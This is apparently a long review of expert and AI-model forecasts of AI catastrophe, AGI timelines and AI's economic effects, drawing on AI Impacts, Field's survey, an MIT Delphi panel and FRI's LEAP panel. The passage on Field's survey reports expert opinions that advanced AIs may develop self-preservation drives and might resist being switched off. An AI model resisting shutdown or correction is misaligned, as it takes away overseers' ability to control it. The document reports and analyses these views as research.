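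Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, covers filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. But Palisade Research, the nonprofit that conducted the interviews, approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

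The survey was also almost two years old when AI Impacts published it, so its respondents had answered before the AI progress and safety incidents of 2025 and 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, compared with 29% who expected it to be bad. Cybernews did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe, so the poll can't show whether the median estimate has changed since 2024, but researchers were evidently still divided.

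### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

The AI Impacts surveys collected many probabilities but little about the reasoning behind them. Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking which arguments they accepted and which AI safety ideas they knew. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, with which he was affiliated.

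To choose his questions, Field went through transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk. He turned their most common objections into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for seven of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agree |
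|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
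| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Field found two clusters of views. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expect AIs to have no goals of their own, think an off switch will be enough and consider the risks overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

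The clusters are groups of opinions that tend to go together, not two separate camps of respondents. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also held views from both sides. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

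The occupational groups disagreed much less about whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves than about whether people can switch them off. Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, which would make the problem more urgent. But these comparisons rest on very few people. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven people, and the industry averages fit a group of 14.

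Field also asked how familiar respondents were with certain technical terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (The paper's abstract gives a more striking figure, that only 21% had ever heard of instrumental convergence, but this can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

Because the least familiar respondents were also the least concerned, Field suggests that communication about AI safety should start with the basic concepts. This advice makes sense if learning the concepts raises concern. For example, a researcher who assumes that an off switch solves the problem may become more worried after first hearing the argument that an AI might resist shutdown.

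But the same correlation could appear even if learning about AI safety had never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI because its recent progress alarmed them. Fifteen of them then read about AI safety, as do eight of the 80 who are not worried, and the reading changes nobody's mind. About 65% of the readers (15 of 23) would be worried, compared with about 6% of the non-readers (five of 77).

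Both could also happen to the same person, who may join an AI safety fellowship because they are already worried, then learn its vocabulary and become more worried. Since most of Field's safety researchers came from a fellowship, his recruitment method probably strengthened the correlation. Recruitment isn't the whole explanation, because Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger survey, where people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give it higher probabilities.

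The most concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning. Skeptics could argue, conversely, that these people worry because they know less about how real systems work. But this correlation has the same weakness, because people who specialize in future AI systems have less reason to learn about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model that Field used to test technical knowledge.

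People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents knew little or nothing about the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, a large part of what the phrase means. Field's test may therefore have classed some people as unfamiliar with an argument they had already considered and either accepted or rejected.

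An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the arguments to randomly chosen people and measuring whether they became more worried. Field included a small experiment of this kind, in which each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. With fewer than 30 readers per passage, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, and a short passage conveys little of what someone who knows a field has learned.

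### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They remain anonymous to each other so that nobody defers to a famous name. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran three rounds on AI risk with 272 experts in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

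The experts listed in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, include professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. They were not a sample of AI researchers. Many work on AI risk for a living, which may make them more worried than a typical machine learning researcher.

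The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

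With no additional measures, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures, it stayed above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

"Catastrophic" has a much broader meaning here than in the tournament, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 that AI experts gave there. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than the tournament's 10% of humanity. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, and an event could do so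 without killing anyone.

A person could therefore consistently give a 15% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under the MIT definition and a 0.1% chance by 2100 under the tournament's. The closest comparison among the forecasts described so far is Samotsvety's 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within a decade, but even that excludes financial and intangible harm.

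The figures rise sharply when the threshold is lowered one more level, to "severe" harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the panel's estimates with the AI risks that large companies acknowledge, adds the probabilities of "severe" and "catastrophic" harm if no additional measures are taken. For the 11 risks it lists, the totals range from 31.7% for AI systems whose workings are hard to understand to 51.9% for false information.

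The MIT figures are also means, whereas the tournament reported medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the question about future AI advances was more than three times the median. If the panel's answers were similarly skewed, its medians would be well below the published means.

The separate risks also can't be added up to get an overall probability of catastrophe, because they overlap heavily. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition between companies. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event.

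NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* blurs these distinctions. The article first quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, then presents the MIT study as a less alarming estimate. It gives the study's definition correctly but reduces the 18 separate results to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Readers therefore see the same probability for human extinction as for an event that might kill nobody.

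## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The surveys of AI researchers and the MIT panel covered different people and different outcomes, so they are a poor basis for comparing professions. In its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI puts the same questions to computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI has surveyed them regularly since June 2025. It calls each survey a wave and plans to run them for three years. Panelists answer on their own, without teams or debates.

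### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and first three waves of the panel, known as LEAP. The researchers wanted prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The panel began with 339 experts. Not everyone answers every wave, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how many responded in August and September 2025.

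| Group | On the panel | Answered Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 |
| General public | about 1,400 | 1,022 |

About four-fifths of the economists are professors, as are just over half of the computer scientists. The policy researchers work at organizations including RAND, Brookings, AI Now and GovAI. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most of the public group had taken an active part in earlier research, and FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

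LEAP looks for experts with professional standing, whereas the 2022 tournament put out an open call on a forum for effective altruists. LEAP also takes much less time, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey. This probably brings in busy people with no special interest in catastrophe, but it also means that some forecasts reflect only a few minutes' thought. The superforecasters seem to put in more effort. They wrote more than 100 words of explanation for 47% of their forecasts, compared with 25% for the experts.

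### Four professions with similar forecasts

The first three waves asked about AI progress, AI in science, and how widely people would use AI. The median expert expected that in 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would consume 7% of US electricity. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

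FRI tested whether forecasts differed by profession by comparing computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers with one another. It used every forecast on which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, and ran 68 comparisons for each of the six pairs of fields, or 408 in total. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%), using the usual 5% threshold. FRI concludes that the four groups largely predict similar futures.

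FRI describes 7.8% as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone should produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, and if the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. They are far from independent, because the same people answered all the questions and many of the questions are related, so the probability of getting that many by chance is higher than 1%. There may still be a few real differences between the fields. With about 60 people in most groups, a test like this will often miss a difference smaller than half the typical spread of answers within a field. But the differences would have to be modest, and FRI found no systematic pattern in them.

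The result goes against the common belief that economists doubt AI progress while people at AI companies expect a lot of it. However, it tests the claim about AI companies only weakly, because three-quarters of the industry panelists work outside the five leading companies. The heads of those five companies expected faster progress than the panel did. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

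A more serious limitation is that these 68 forecasts covered AI progress and adoption rather than danger. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts of AI test scores for 2030, but their probabilities of an AI catastrophe differed almost sixfold. Economists and computer scientists who agree about electricity use could likewise disagree about how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

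Superforecasters differed from the experts more often than the expert fields differed from each other. About 30% of the comparisons between superforecasters and experts showed a significant difference, compared with under 8% of those between fields. Combining all the experts into one group makes it possible to detect differences about a fifth smaller, which is far too little to explain this gap. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on 69%. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. The exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and the experts expected 25%.

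Most of the disagreement among experts was between people in the same profession. The forecasts of two economists chosen at random are therefore likely to differ by much more than the average economist's forecast differs from the average computer scientist's. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Many other questions asked for a range as well as a best guess, which let Murphy and colleagues separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. The two each accounted for about half of the total variation.

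### A question about other panelists

One question in the first wave was badly worded, and FRI at first misreported the answers. The question described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cancer cures. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

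But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A reader noticed the mismatch, and a blogger called titotal worked through the consequences.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it does not. On average, the panelist should expect the share choosing "rapid" to be

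*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* = 20%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, the answer is 26%, although the panelist thinks rapid progress is only 20% likely. Someone who expected 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happened would also answer 26%, however likely they thought rapid progress was.

The best answer also depends on how FRI scores the question. FRI used squared error, so the same panelist should answer with their average, 26%. If FRI had scored each answer by how far it was from the truth, without squaring, they should have answered 10%, the share they think most likely. Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. titotal suspected that many panelists had instead given their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had. The 23% probably combines answers to different questions.

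In November 2025 FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended asking about other panelists because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Asking this way also lets someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. titotal accepted that forecasts need checking but wanted FRI to ask for people's own probabilities as well. He and Karger agreed that the error, in one of 18 questions, did not undermine the report's other results.

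The reader who spotted the mismatch also objected to the scenarios. Murphy and colleagues summarize slow progress as AI staying close to its 2025 abilities, but the full description includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who thought even that was unlikely by 2030 had no slower option to choose. FRI used slow and rapid scenarios again when it asked about catastrophes, so its "slow" forecasts still assume some progress in AI.

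### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, panelists were asked when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

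This time FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily leave out. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance rises to 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% between those two dates. These figures are approximate because they combine medians.

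The superforecasters' slightly earlier date is surprising, since they had expected less progress than experts in the first three waves. They also expected faster progress on METR's measure of how long a software task, in hours of expert human work, AI systems can complete reliably. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. In this wave, at least, superforecasters did not generally expect slower AI progress than experts, so if they are still less worried about catastrophe than AI specialists, slower timelines are unlikely to be the reason.

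Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025, which shows how the same people's views changed over nine months. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

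| Average level expected by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, without an organized debate between them. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, presumably because of what they had seen AI do since their first forecasts. But most individuals changed little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

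In the same wave, most superforecasters (70%) and experts (58%) expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Catastrophe after slow and rapid progress

FRI asked about catastrophe in Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. As in the tournament, it defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The middle row shows forecasts that don't assume either scenario and comes from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

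| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the forecast risk fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Both worried and unworried panelists attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

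The fivefold increase does not quite measure how much danger AI progress itself would add. Panelists who imagine rapid progress may also imagine reckless competition between companies, or governments failing to regulate them, which would be dangerous for other reasons too. The 2% also covers many futures in which progress is slow until 2030 but AI becomes very capable in the following 70 years.

The earlier dispute about the 23% matters here because combining the slow and rapid forecasts into one requires the probability of each scenario. The shares from the first wave are not probabilities, and they date from the summer of 2025, before the panel raised its expectations of AI. If they were probabilities, slow progress would have a 28% chance, rapid progress 23% and moderate progress the remaining 49%. The experts' overall 5% for 2100 would then imply a risk of about 4.4% after moderate progress,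 which falls between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. The experts' direct answer of 5% is a better guide to what they believe than a figure calculated from these shares.

That 5% is well below the 12% that AI experts gave for the same threshold and date in 2022, and above the superforecasters' 2.13%. Even when FRI told the LEAP experts to assume rapid progress by 2030, their median was 10%, still below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. Four years of fast AI progress between the two studies should, if anything, have made people more worried. The forecasts more likely differ because FRI recruited different people. It chose the LEAP experts for their standing in their fields, and most of them are not AI scientists. The LEAP panelists also spent less time on the question and had not spent months debating it.

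FRI's highlights from Wave 9 give the median forecasts for catastrophe only for the experts as a whole. They don't show whether economists and computer scientists agree about catastrophe as closely as they do about progress, or whether superforecasters on the panel are still less worried than experts.

FRI also asked about the risk of the same number of deaths from any cause. After rapid progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. FRI divided each expert's AI forecast by their total forecast to find the share of the risk they attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds after rapid progress and about 30% after slow progress. Some panelists argued that AI would soon play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe. Others thought that the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

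### A much smaller disaster

The order of the groups changed when FRI lowered the threshold to an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median chance of such an event by the end of 2050 was 70%, the experts' was 62%, and the public's was 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. That implies an overall chance by 2035 of about 35% for superforecasters and 31% for experts.

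Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A single bus or airliner crash could meet the threshold if AI caused it.

At this threshold, superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than the experts and twice as pessimistic as the public, so they don't simply expect new technology to be harmless. The experts gave a 62% chance of an event of this size by 2050 but only a 2% chance of a catastrophe by then. Their catastrophe forecasts are low because, although they think AI will probably cause a disaster, they doubt it would become enormous.

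Wave 9 also covered harms that may not involve deaths, including authoritarianism and cybercrime. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progressed rapidly. Experts who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship. On cybercrime, the median expert expected people to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

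How governments react partly determines whether small disasters prevent large ones. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI decided the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

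Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, helped write the first LEAP report and advises the panel, but he doubts that anyone can usefully forecast the largest risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and his co-author call LEAP extremely valuable in general but argue that existential risk from AI is a special case. They say people trust probabilities because most of those they see, such as weather forecasts, come from a tested method, whereas a probability of extinction by AI can be only a guess. A government that imposes burdensome rules has to be able to justify them to citizens who disagree, and they argue that a forecaster's number alone is not a reason those citizens could accept.

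The same objection applies to LEAP's 5% forecast for 2100, even though a catastrophe under its definition could leave 90% of humanity alive. It applies less to the forecasts of smaller disasters and cybercrime losses, many of which FRI will be able to check within a few years. The results could show which panelists understand how AI causes harm, though forecasting a disaster that kills 50 people is very different from forecasting one that kills 800 million.

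### The same question for language models

In September 2026 FRI began asking AI systems the catastrophe question as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes language models that produce new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At the launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI had picked them by their scores on an index that Epoch calculates from many tests of AI ability. FRI reports the median of the four forecasts.

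| Event | Date | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Language models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | By 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | By 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' median forecast was higher than the experts' in every row, and about three times as high for an AI catastrophe by 2050. On that question, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, slightly less than the median expert, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest figure, 7.5%. Since the median of the four models was 6%, the other two must have given between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the rest.

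The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) argues that such forecasts deserve attention because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's own test of forecasting accuracy. Models also don't get tired, so FRI can ask them about far more outcomes and dates than it could ask a person. But a test can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. For a catastrophe by 2100, the models lack feedback, as the superforecasters did.

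The models were trained on text that people wrote, including many arguments and estimates about AI risk, and can look up more while preparing a forecast, so they are not an independent group of experts. People who worry about AI catastrophe probably write about it more than others do, which could push the models' figures up. Their 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% from the tournament's AI experts, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the models are repeating a published opinion. The four models also come from only two companies, whose training methods could give them similar tendencies. Agreement between a model and a group of people is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never read each other's work.

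FRI also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than they expect. Each model forecast the highest score that any AI would reach on Epoch's index by March 2027, then assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This multiplied the models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase is far smaller than the experts' twelvefold difference between slow and rapid progress, but the models' scenario was a modest surprise over six months, while the experts compared two very different versions of 2030. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions like this one among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Alexander thinks AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers now need to find out how quickly their performance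 declines on other kinds.

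## Economists and AI experts on the economic effects of AI

The economists and computer scientists on LEAP had similar expectations of AI progress, but people who agree about progress can still disagree about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their survey covers growth, jobs and inequality in the United States, not catastrophe.

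### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked for companies that develop or apply leading AI models, and 25 worked on AI policy at US think tanks and similar organizations. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey, far longer than LEAP's experts spend on each wave. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and gave prizes for the best explanations.

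Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey, and later excluded 26 who did not fit their definitions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, calls the participants "leading economists". This overstates their standing, since about 63% had never published in a top five economics journal, and only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists whom the researchers had invited. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those who did not. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for a difference in opinion between people who accept such an invitation and people who ignore it.

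### Three versions of 2030

Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that would take a person five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

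The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. This wording avoids the confusion in LEAP's first wave, which asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
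|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The averages were close, but individuals differed widely. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### Forecasts of growth and work

Participants forecast each economic measure four times, once based on their overall view of the future and once assuming each of the three scenarios. The next table gives their median forecasts of average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which was 2.4% over the five years to 2025.

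| GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, but their overall forecast is close to the recent trend. It is still higher than most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029 from governments, banks and other institutions, and eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

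The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to annual growth, making the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. Growth would then be 3.5% a year, below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

The AI experts disagreed among themselves about growth in the late 2040s much more than the economists did. Assuming rapid AI progress, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. The more cautious members of both groups gave similar forecasts, but at least half of the AI experts forecast faster growth than three-quarters of the economists did.

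The main measure for jobs was labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Labor force participation | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
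| Public | 62.0% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Part of the decline comes from an aging population rather than AI. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' median forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 after slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs". That phrase is imprecise, because participation also falls when people stop looking for work they no longer need, and some respondents expected AI to make people rich enough to prefer leisure. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 after rapid progress, though the AI experts expected 8%.

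Economists also expected wealth to become more concentrated. The richest tenth of households owned 71% of US wealth in 2023, and the median economist expected them to own 75% in 2050, or 80% if AI progressed rapidly. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists did, but smaller gains for ordinary households. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the median household to earn $95,000 in 2050, compared with the economists' $100,000. They also expected workers to receive 40% of the economy's income, compared with the economists' 45%.

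The public and economists made similar economic forecasts but favored different policies. Among the public, 57% wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 14% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them supported.

### Pace or effects

Two people may expect different growth because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive or about what it would do. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly disagree about the pace of AI progress and largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread.

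They treat the forecaster, *I*, and the scenario, *R*, as if both were drawn at random. The scenario is either rapid or not, because they combine slow and moderate progress into one. If *Y* is the outcome, such as GDP growth, its variance has four parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". From left to right, the parts measure each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, disagreement between forecasters about that growth, each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are.

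Karger and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. Forecaster A thinks rapid progress is 40% likely and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Forecaster B thinks it is 10% likely and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it does not.

Disagreement about the pace of progress equals the variance of the two probabilities multiplied by the square of the difference that rapid progress makes to growth. Each probability is 15 points from their average of 25%, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The pair's combined forecast is 7.6% growth after rapid progress (weighted towards A's forecast because A gave that scenario a higher probability) and 2.24% otherwise, a difference of 5.36 points. Disagreement about pace is therefore 0.0225 × 5.36², or about 0.65.

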